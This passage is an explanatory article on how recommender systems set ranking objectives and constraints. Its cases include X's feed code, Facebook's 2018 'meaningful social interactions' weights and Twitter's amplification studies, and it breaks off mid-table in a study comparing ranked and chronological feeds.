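# Fair and accountable ranking in recommender systems: objectives, constraints and audits

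## How a ranking objective and its constraints work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a collection too large for them to look through. Social media feeds, shop listings, video sites and job boards all use recommender systems. The software gives every candidate item a number, the ranking score, and puts the items with the highest scores at the top. Engineers tune the score to make some quantity, called the objective, as large as possible. They may also have to respect a constraint, which is a limit the system must meet even if that lowers the objective. Companies usually set both the objective and the constraints, though courts, legislators and public broadcasters have set some too.

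Early recommender systems, in the late 1990s, relied on similarity, so someone who liked three films was recommended others that fans of those films had liked. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) date the shift away from this approach to 2006–2010, the years of the Netflix Prize, a contest that rewarded accurate prediction of film ratings. Before then, researchers had often also asked users about trust, usefulness and satisfaction. Afterwards, much of the effort went into accuracy on test data. Most systems now predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, which platforms can collect in bulk without questioning users.

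### From a pool of posts to a feed

In an unusually detailed public example, X (formerly Twitter) published the code of its "For You" feed with a description that lists its stages in order (X, 2026).

The system first selects candidate posts. One store holds recent posts from the accounts a user follows. Another component searches all other posts. It turns the user's history and each post into comparable lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

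A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the user's past engagement to estimate the probability of each of fifteen reactions to each remaining post. These range from obvious reactions, such as a like or a reply, to slight ones, such as expanding a photo or lingering on the post. The four negative reactions are marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author.

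A scorer then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the company attaches to that reaction. Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, so a post that many readers would probably report sinks. Twitter was the first major platform to publish a formula of this kind, in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

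X applies its re-ordering rules last. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, keeps the highest-scoring posts, and removes spam, violent material and deleted posts. X built its transformer so that the prediction for one post does not depend on which other posts are in the batch, which keeps scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. But this also means that no prediction reflects whether the feed already contains other posts by the same person, so X has to apply limits on the feed as a whole at a later stage.

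### Two posts and two sets of weights

Suppose a feed has room for one post and scores posts only on likes and comments. Post A has a like probability of 0.10 and a comment probability of 0.01. Post B has a like probability of 0.05 and a comment probability of 0.04. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.65, so the feed shows B. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so the feed shows A.

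The order flips at a comment weight of about 1.67. Only the ratio of the weights matters here, so weights of 2 and 30 would give the same order as 1 and 15.

The predictions are identical in both cases, and improving them would not settle whether a comment is worth fifteen likes or one. In its 2018 engagement weights, described in the next section, Facebook also weighted comments well above likes. Outsiders can study such choices by simulation. For example, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) models X with 50,000 simulated users and four predicted reactions, and varies only the scoring rule.

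### What the score stands in for

A like is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Even a company with a measurable goal, such as sales, needs proxies, because it has to score individual items, while sales depend on what a customer does over days or months.

Engineers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba have tried to learn the weights from data instead of picking them by hand (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *DCEO*). They worked on product search, where the existing score was a weighted sum of the logarithms of predictions, but the problem of choosing weights is the same. They started from 17 predicted scores, including the probability of a click and the probability that a click leads to a purchase above a certain price. For every search request, one neural network sets weights on these scores and combines them into a proxy score, which becomes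 an extra term in the ranking formula. During training, a second network estimates how much each shopper will spend over four days, given the average proxy score of the items that shopper saw. The engineers adjust the first network so that a 5% rise in the proxy score brings the largest estimated rise in spending.

That last step differs from choosing the proxy that best predicts spending. For example, rich shoppers may look at costly goods and also spend a lot, but moving costly goods up everyone's results might not make anyone spend more. When Zhang and colleagues trained for prediction alone, a 5% increase in the proxy went with an estimated 2.2% increase in sales value, compared with 5.3% for their full method. These estimates come from a network trained on past logs, and hidden differences between shoppers could bias them. The 41-day live test provides firmer evidence. The learned weights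 raised sales value by 0.36%, clicks by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% compared with a conventional sales proxy.

The learned weights depended on the goal the engineers set. When the goal was to maximise four-day clicks, the system put 0.999 of its weight on the probability of a click. That weight fell to 0.531 for the number of purchases and 0.404 for sales value. For sales value, another 0.205 went to the probability that a click leads to a purchase above 1,000. The engineers still had to choose what to value when they named the goal in the training code, and every goal in the test was commercial. Zhang and colleagues write that choosing the objective requires human oversight, and that their method may change how much exposure different merchants get.

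They also describe how a proxy metric can mislead. Suppose a platform pushes down items that people are likely to dislike. The share of items that draw a dislike falls, but the total number of dislikes may rise because people enjoy the service more and use it more. Anyone who judged the change by that total would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Some platforms add non-engagement signals of an item's value, such as survey answers or quality ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff of seven major platforms. The participants saw much unrealised potential in these signals but also serious obstacles, including the quantity and quality of the data. Few users answer surveys, so a platform that wants a survey value for every post has to predict most of those values.

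### The price of a constraint

Suppose the company in the two-post example asks some users whether posts were worth their time and trains a model to predict the answers. The model predicts a survey value of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Management keeps the weights of 1 and 15 but requires the average survey value of the posts shown to be at least 0.45.

Let $x$ be the share of viewings that go to A. The average survey value is $0.3 + 0.3x$, and the expected engagement, measured by the weighted score, is $0.65 - 0.40x$. The rule requires $x$ to be at least one half. Engagement falls as $x$ rises, so the company does best by showing each post half the time. Expected engagement then drops from 0.65 to 0.45, a loss of 0.20 units for a gain of 0.15 units of survey value, or 1.33 units of engagement per unit of survey value. Economists call this ratio the shadow price of the constraint.

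If the company drops the rule and instead adds 1.33 times each post's survey value to its score, A gets 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05 and B gets 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, so the posts tie. B would always win with a smaller weight, and A with a larger one. At this weight, the company loses nothing by splitting the viewings evenly, as the rule required. A constraint on an average can therefore be rewritten as a weight. Anyone who puts a weight on survey value is also deciding how much of the original score to trade for it, whether or not they think of it that way.

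The fixed weight and the rule stop being interchangeable once conditions change. If A's engagement score falls from 0.25 to 0.20, its total under the fixed weight drops to 1.00, so B takes every viewing and the average survey value falls to 0.3, though nobody decided that it should. Under the rule, the even split stays, and the weight on survey value needed to maintain it rises to 1.50. A company that wants predictable revenue will prefer the fixed weight, while a regulator who wants to know that a floor holds has good reason to ask for the rule.

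A rule must also specify what it averages over. If every viewing had to reach 0.45, the company could never show B, and engagement would fall to 0.25 instead of 0.45. An average over all users would let the company show half of them only A and the other half only B. De Pasquale and colleagues make a similar distinction between fairness at each recommendation and fairness over time. They favour treating fairness as a soft constraint, a term inside the objective, and judging it over a longer period, since a strict rule at every step may greatly reduce engagement in the short run. This flexibility makes the ranking team's work easier, but it also makes it harder to check whether the team kept its promise.

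### The trade-off curve, and a marketplace inside it

The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, is the outer edge of a plot of every combination of engagement and survey value that some ranking could achieve. At any point on the curve, one goal can improve only if the other gets worse. With posts A and B alone, the curve is a straight line whose slope represents the 1.33 units of engagement lost for each unit of survey value gained. With many posts it normally bends, because a company first makes the swaps that lose the least engagement per unit of survey value, and each further gain then requires giving up more.

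A ranking can also sit inside the curve, where it could improve on both engagement and survey value. For example, a post C might have an engagement score of 0.30 and a survey value of 0.35, while a mix of A and B with the same survey value would have an engagement score of 0.58. If a company's feed shows C, adding a constraint might not reduce its engagement below the current level.

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) estimated these trade-offs in a real marketplace, using data on 166,039 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. Expedia had ordered the hotels randomly in about 30% of the searches, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. Cheaper hotels and hotels with broad appeal gained more from moving up the list. Greminger then modeled shoppers who scroll, click and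 perhaps book, and simulated rankings for three goals: revenue, the number of transactions, and consumer welfare, meaning the value of a choice to the consumer minus the effort of finding it. The same ranking served both welfare and transactions, since both require putting appealing hotels where people will come across them.

| Change compared with a random order | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for welfare and transactions | Ranking for revenue |
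|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.40% | +5.88% | +10.54% |
| Transactions | +1.83% | +12.09% | +9.78% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | −5.54% | +0.70% |
| Consumer welfare per search | +$0.02 | +$0.11 | +$0.08 |
| Consumer welfare per person who booked | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Both new rankings beat Expedia's on revenue, transactions and welfare, so by these estimates Expedia was well inside the frontier. The trade-off between the two new rankings is modest. A platform that moved from the revenue ranking to the welfare ranking would lose about 4% of its revenue, and each person who booked would gain $2.90. The gains per search are tiny because most searches end without a booking.

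The reliability of this result depends on the model, because Greminger simulated the rankings rather than testing them on live customers. The simulations assume that the platform knows shoppers' preferences and earns a fixed share of the price, and they leave out sponsored listings. Earlier work on the same data found sharper conflicts. Raluca Ursu's 2018 study, as Greminger reports it, found that ranking by appeal to consumers lowered revenue in three of four destinations. *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* describes a possible tension between revenue and consumer benefit, but its consumer-oriented ranking also beat Expedia's on both.

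Greminger attributes the disagreement to how the older models treat low positions. In those models, shoppers are aware of every hotel on the list, but the lower ones take more effort to inspect. In Greminger's model, shoppers discover a hotel only if they scroll to it, and this matches the observed fall in bookings down the page much better. The better fit is a decent reason to prefer the model's estimates, at least for one company's hotel listings more than a decade ago. The trade-off may be larger elsewhere. Hotel shoppers and a booking site both gain from a booking, but a company that earns money from time spent on its feed may have no such common interest with its users.

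### Good for whom, who decides, and who checks

Arguments about a ranking often confuse three separate questions. One is whom the objective benefits. A ranking serves users, but it also distributes attention among providers, the people or firms whose items it ranks, and it can affect society at large, for instance through what voters read. Greminger's three goals cover the platform and its customers, and treat hotels only as things to book. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor of what users want would not divide exposure fairly among providers, because attention gathers at the top of a list and a small difference in score can become a large difference in audience. Advertisers also have a stake. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that social media companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they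 can sell, which makes the feeds good for advertisers first and users second.

The floor of 0.45 in the example could come from a product manager, a court settlement or a statute. The ranking would be calculated the same way in each case, but the source of the floor would determine who could lower it to 0.40 in a bad quarter.

Companies test ranking changes by showing them to a random group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. Most of these tests are short. To measure effects that build up slowly, such as people tiring of a feed and leaving, a company can use a holdout, a random group of users it keeps off a design change for a long time. Alibaba's 41-day test is longer than many, but it is still too short to show much about effects over a year, and its objective covered only the next four days. Companies also run holdouts themselves, so a holdout is not an independent check.

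In an audit, someone outside the ranking team checks whether a stated objective or constraint is being met. Besides the formula, an outsider auditing the 0.45 floor would need a record of which posts the feed showed, the survey value predicted for each, and enough real survey answers to test whether those predictions were accurate.

Publishing code therefore falls short of an audit, though companies sometimes present it as something close to one. When X released more of its code in 2026, it said that it wanted people to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair", as Social Media Today reported. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered that code less transparent than it might appear, because a trained model now controls the selection and any bias may lie in what the model has learned. *A Code-Level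 Audit of X* (2026) checks its own statements about the code against one fixed version, so that others can repeat the work. Such a check can establish what the published rules are, but only the company holds the data needed to tell whether the live feed follows them and how this affects users.

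## Facebook's engagement weights from 2018

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. Users had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed that. Staff never worked out why, though they suspected that video and other professional material played a part. They feared that users would eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reconstructed this history for The Wall Street Journal from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked.

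In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. The company also wanted to stop a decline in comments and posts, but said much less about this in public.

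### Choosing the points

The ranking team had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they did it, drawing on an internal note from December 2017. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. The team also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used them to predict how many more posts their authors would write.

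| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give different points for event replies, but the other numbers agree.)

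The scale therefore depended heavily on how feedback affects the person who posted. That makes sense if the aim is to get people to post again, but most people looking at a feed are there to read. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, pointed out to Metz that the note does not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Because the test measured length, a five-word insult counted as much as a five-word condolence. A significant comment was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points even between strangers. In the earlier example, a comment weight of 30 would give the much-discussed post B a score of 1.25 and the better-liked post A a score of 0.40.

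### How publishers and political parties adapted

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. One of BuzzFeed's recent successes was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

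BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's analysts found a similar pattern that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same was true for 13 other popular publishers. A memo on the findings warned that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their audiences.

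Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

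These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an interest in blaming the algorithm. The 80% figure is an estimate by the people who wrote the posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts from the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, which would have raised tempers under any formula. Still, publishers and parties in several countries, with little else in common, described the same incentive. Many of them very likely believed Facebook rewarded negativity and posted accordingly. The size of the effect on the tone of public posts is much less certain.

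Facebook usually tested a new ranking by comparing users who had it with everyone else, which was a poor way to detect changes in what publishers post. A publisher writes the same posts for everybody, so if it switches to angrier ones, both groups see them and the comparison misses the change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* notes that publishers report effects that experiments on individual users do not capture. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers should study such effects directly, because people who post learn from the ranking what spreads and so gradually change what there is to rank.

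### What the change did for Facebook and its users

MSI worked for a while as a way to revive activity. Tests in August 2018 showed comments falling more slowly and, for the most part, more people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. However, Metz cites a later internal note that lists revenue and time spent looking at News Feed, the main feed, among the gains of 2018. The two accounts may rely on different measures.

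The gains were uneven and did not last. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer helped increase sessions (visits to the app).

Facebook's public reason for the change was well-being, but its own results on this were disappointing. A 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a holdout group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were of similar size, the survey would probably have detected an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In another holdout test that year, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer,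 many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

The 2018 weights partly worked as intended. According to one internal memo, posts from people's closer contacts were more reliable and more valuable to users than posts from distant acquaintances. The problems came mostly from the points for reshares and comments, which favoured public posts that provoked people.

### Cutting the angry reaction

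Starting in 2017, Facebook counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much as likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) in The Washington Post. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

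According to Metz, all the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would drop to zero around October 1. "Love" and "sad" kept their higher weights. The team had been choosing between 0 and 0.5 for anger, and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend to outsiders. The same update filtered out deleted comments and single-character comments, but longer angry comments would still have counted.

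A bigger dispute concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the score that raised a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her meeting notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

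That condition turned the goal into something like a constraint. Staff could reduce false and divisive posts as much as they liked, provided that MSI did not fall materially. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook defended the goal and the way it had set the weights. It told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. It also said it had run three tests at different strengths before launch. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson quoted by Canal Meio, said in 2021 that the goal of encouraging interaction between family and friends "remains unchanged" and that the company keeps refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation in some way, which is why Facebook had a team to find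 and reduce the damage. Andy Stone, another spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

Stone is right that partisanship has a long history, but that doesn't rebut the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the weights led publishers and parties to post worse things. Backstrom makes a stronger point, that people will game any formula. It is therefore more useful to compare weights by how much gaming they encourage.

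### A model of good and bad weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, turned this into a mathematical model. Two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one producer's item is more valuable to the user than the other's. Value here means what the user would think of the item on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours, such as clicks and likes, and ranks the items by a weighted sum. For an item of value $v$, the prediction for behaviour $j$ is

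$$y_j = v + b_j + e_j + \xi_j$$

The term $b_j$ is the user's bias towards that behaviour on that item, for reasons unrelated to value. The term $e_j$ is the producer's effort to manipulate the behaviour, and $\xi_j$ is random error in the prediction. Any of the three can make a signal unreliable.

A behaviour is *value-faithful* if users are much more likely to do it with a better item than with a worse one. Likes are more faithful than clicks, because people click on many things they turn out not to value. A behaviour is *noisy* if the platform predicts it poorly, often because the behaviour is rare. It is *strategy-robust* if it is hard for producers to manipulate.

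Leave manipulation aside at first. The best weight for the user is then proportional to faithfulness divided by noise:

$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\mathrm{VF}_j$ is the expected gap between the two items on behaviour $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. Suppose a thumbs-up in a survey separates good items from bad ones twice as well as a like does, but its predictions have four times the variance because few people answer surveys. It should get half the weight of a like. The better signal can deserve the smaller weight, which is easy to get wrong when setting weights by intuition.

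Suppose each producer responds by choosing how much effort to put into each behaviour, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort.

| Change in a behaviour | Effect on the user, with the user's best weights | Effect on producers, with the producers' best weights |
|---|---|---|
| More value-faithful | Better off | Better off |
| Noisier | Worse off | Can go either way |
| Harder to manipulate | No effect | Better off |

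The result in the last row follows because the two producers face the same costs and so make the same effort. Their efforts cancel out, and the better item comes first as often as before. The effort only wastes resources, and the producers waste less when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

Noise has a mixed effect on producers because they put in the most effort when the competition is close. With almost no noise, the better item wins whatever they do, and with a great deal, luck decides. In between, a little extra effort may change the ranking. More faithful signals also help producers by making the competition more uneven, which gives them less reason to put effort into it.

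The claim that users lose nothing from manipulation assumes that each item's value stays fixed. That assumption fits a clickbait headline on an unchanged article, but the Polish party changed what it posted. When manipulation makes the items themselves worse, a user can be shown the better of two items and still be worse off than before. The model therefore understates how much users in Facebook's case should care about signals that are easy to game.

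The three properties help explain what went wrong with MSI. Comments were an unfaithful signal because people write them to object as well as to approve. Political parties and publishers quickly learned to provoke comments and reshares. Learning the weights from data, as Alibaba did, might not have prevented this. Milli and colleagues note that automated methods usually cannot account for strategic responses, which people may be better at anticipating.

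They also applied their framework to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users gave them more value than weights that ignored noise. Those weights also reduced misinformation and favoured higher-quality websites, though they were not chosen to do either. Because the analysis used past data, it could not show how publishers would have reacted to the new weights.

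### When the majority's taste hides the minority's

Engagement can be misleading even when nobody is gaming it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform where most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the platform does not know at first which users are which. At each visit, the platform shows a set of items, and the user either picks the best one or does something else.

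Suppose a popular video is worth 1 to everybody, doing something else is worth 0.8, and a niche video is worth 5 to one user in ten and nothing to the rest. A user with niche tastes who sees only popular videos will watch one, because 1 is more than 0.8. The platform records a success and has little reason to look further, but the user misses a video worth five times as much.

In the model, optimising for engagement can cause large losses of this kind. The proposed remedy is to show new users a mix of popular and niche items and learn from what they pick. This need not reduce engagement much, since people who dislike the niche items can still choose a popular one from the same set. The more weight the platform gives to the future, the closer this policy comes to the best achievable level of both engagement and value. The result assumes simplified users, and such exploration would reduce engagement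 more in a feed that plays one video at a time.

### What companies learned from surveys and quality ratings

Platforms have tried to make up for the weaknesses of engagement with quality ratings and surveys about single items. A quality rating is a judgement of an item that does not depend on who sees it. Google pays raters to score search results against published guidelines, and YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalist or authoritative. In its surveys, Facebook asked users whether a post was "worth your time". The public evidence for these signals is uneven, and much of it comes from the same leak as the MSI documents.

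Any alternative to ranking by engagement has to compete with its strong experimental results. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that when platforms compare engagement-ranked feeds with unranked, chronological ones, users of the ranked feeds consistently spend more time and are more likely to keep coming back.

In 2019 Facebook ran an experiment called the Minimum Integrity Holdout, in which it removed the quality terms from some users' feeds, including its predictions of clickbait and of authoritative sources. Those users spent less time on Facebook. Ravi Iyer, one of the researchers behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, had worked at Meta for four and a half years. He explained in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that the benefit of the quality terms took two years to appear, while short-term engagement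 figures moved in the opposite direction. A team that relied on a two-week test would therefore have rejected the quality terms.

The workshop paper's section on surveys is more cautious than its summary, which says that asking users what they want to see can increase retention further. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers *correlated* with long-term retention, but other surveys had shown no such link, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. People who enjoy a platform may both stay longer and answer its surveys more favorably, which would produce a correlation even if using the answers in ranking had no effect on retention.

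Experiments show that surveys and similar feedback can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also built a model that predicted dislike from light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using that model in the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. These results don't show how either change affected retention.

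A survey is also a proxy, and its wording strongly affects the answers. Staff at several platforms found that users answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, hardly anyone gives less than a 4, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question because its answers suit them. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. That would give it a popular-sounding reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote.

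Broader outcomes, such as well-being and polarisation, are harder to move. Even large ranking changes have typically shifted them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works". It said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly raise their general well-being.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, says the use of surveys for ranking is "far from pervasive", despite the promising results. Iyer told Hendrix that quality signals are add-ons and that engagement still carries the most weight.

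### An experiment in ranking by repeated surveys

Researchers from the University of Toronto, UC Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and KAIST have tried to test a more ambitious use of surveys on Facebook. Working with nonprofits, they spent two years planning the study with Meta, Facebook's parent company, and described the design in WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*.

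Paid volunteers answer the same survey repeatedly over three months. It asks about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends and getting useful advice. The researchers model how the answers relate to the sources and topics in each person's feed. In a second round, they use the model to choose the posts that should lead to the best answers over time.

The second round is the better test of whether ranking affects people's answers. The first can show only that some feeds are correlated with better answers, and people with supportive friends would have both better feeds and better answers however posts were ranked. The study may also need many participants to detect an effect, since ranking changes rarely have much effect on how people feel about a platform overall.

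The contract, also unusual, bars Meta from altering or delaying publication except for legitimate privacy or confidentiality reasons. If the project stops, the researchers may say publicly why. They write key parts of the code that Meta runs, and the results belong to the public domain. Meta pays the University of Toronto to manage the academic side, but no outside researcher receives money from Meta. The experiment had not begun when the WIRED article appeared, and the team does not appear to have published any results since.

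### Meta's objective in 2026

Lawsuits over harm to young users have since forced Meta's executives to describe its goals under oath. In Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer suggested that Zuckerberg had misled Congress in 2024 by saying that Meta did not tell its teams to maximise time on its apps, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screentime* (2026). Zuckerberg answered that the company had dropped such goals. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reported that most of the internal documents about "time spent" dated from 2017 or 2018. But the lawyer also showed jurors later "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to the Daily Journal. These may have been forecasts rather than instructions to increase use, but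 staff who saw them would still know that an increase counted as success.

At a trial in Tennessee that August, Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, testified that the algorithm is "tuned to drive value for people" and not to maximise time (MLex, 2026). She added that optimising for time would make Instagram's advertising less lucrative. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist told the same jury the goal was more *sessions* by teenagers, though he admitted that their time in the app had also been rising.

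On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta similarly told investors that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*.

Meta may well be telling the truth when it denies maximising time, but sessions are still a form of engagement, and the ranking team was already judging MSI by its effect on them in early 2019. Sessions increase when people come back more often, whether because the app is useful to them or out of habit, so an increase does not necessarily reflect value. Zuckerberg's stated assumption that people will do more of something if it is valuable does not distinguish between these two reasons for coming back.

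The testimony and exhibits in these reports cover goals and forecasts and do not include the current ranking weights. Outsiders know the 2018 weights because Haugen leaked documents containing them, which outlets such as Gizmodo published, but they do not know how many likes a comment counts for on Facebook today.

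## Twitter and X: engagement, time order and stated preference compared

Twitter has long let users choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Researchers can use the chronological feed as a baseline to measure what ranking changes. Twitter's staff did this before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and two academic teams did it in 2023, the year Musk renamed the platform X. Musk has also published much of the ranking code, so outsiders can test how much they can learn from the code and how much they need experiments.

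### Which politicians gained reach

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological feed. This holdout was still running in 2020 and included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a 4% sample of everyone else. The research team included Twitter employees, and only the company had the data.

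They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on a user's screen for half a second. The amplification of a group of politicians is then

$$A = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw their tweets}}{\text{share of holdout users who saw their tweets}} - 1$$

At 0%, ranking makes no difference to the group's reach. At 100%, ranking doubles it.

The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries it helped the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gaps were widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in Britain, where Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Being in government did not explain the pattern,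 since Canada's Conservatives were in opposition. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

The gap disappeared when politicians were measured individually. Some gained 400% and others lost reach, but party made no significant difference. The group and individual results can both be true because audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach 100 different people in time order, and ranking doubles each audience to 200. If both now reach the same 200 people, the party's reach is still 200, so its amplification is 0%, but if their audiences don't overlap, its reach is 400 and its amplification is 100%. Ranking may therefore have spread the right's tweets across more varied audiences without amplifying the typical right-wing politician more than others.

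The results for American news sites were less clear. Using one organisation's ratings of media bias, partisan right sites gained slightly more than partisan left sites, and both gained more than centrist sites. Using another organisation's ratings, partisan left sites gained noticeably less than most other groups.

The holdout is an unusually good baseline because its members had never used the ranked feed. They still saw posts that other users had found through ranking and shared, which made the two groups' feeds more alike, so the true effects are probably larger than the measured ones. The study cannot show why the right gained more. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. If right-wing parties posted more of what people react to, a formula that rewarded reactions would have helped them even with no rule about party.

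### Asking users what they wanted to see

Reach doesn't measure whether people were glad to see a post. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users to rate the tweets themselves. They recruited 806 American users through an online work platform in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers used Twitter's API, which lets outside software request data, to get the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order.

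| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | | −0.17 |
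| Reader's feelings towards their own side | | +0.08 |

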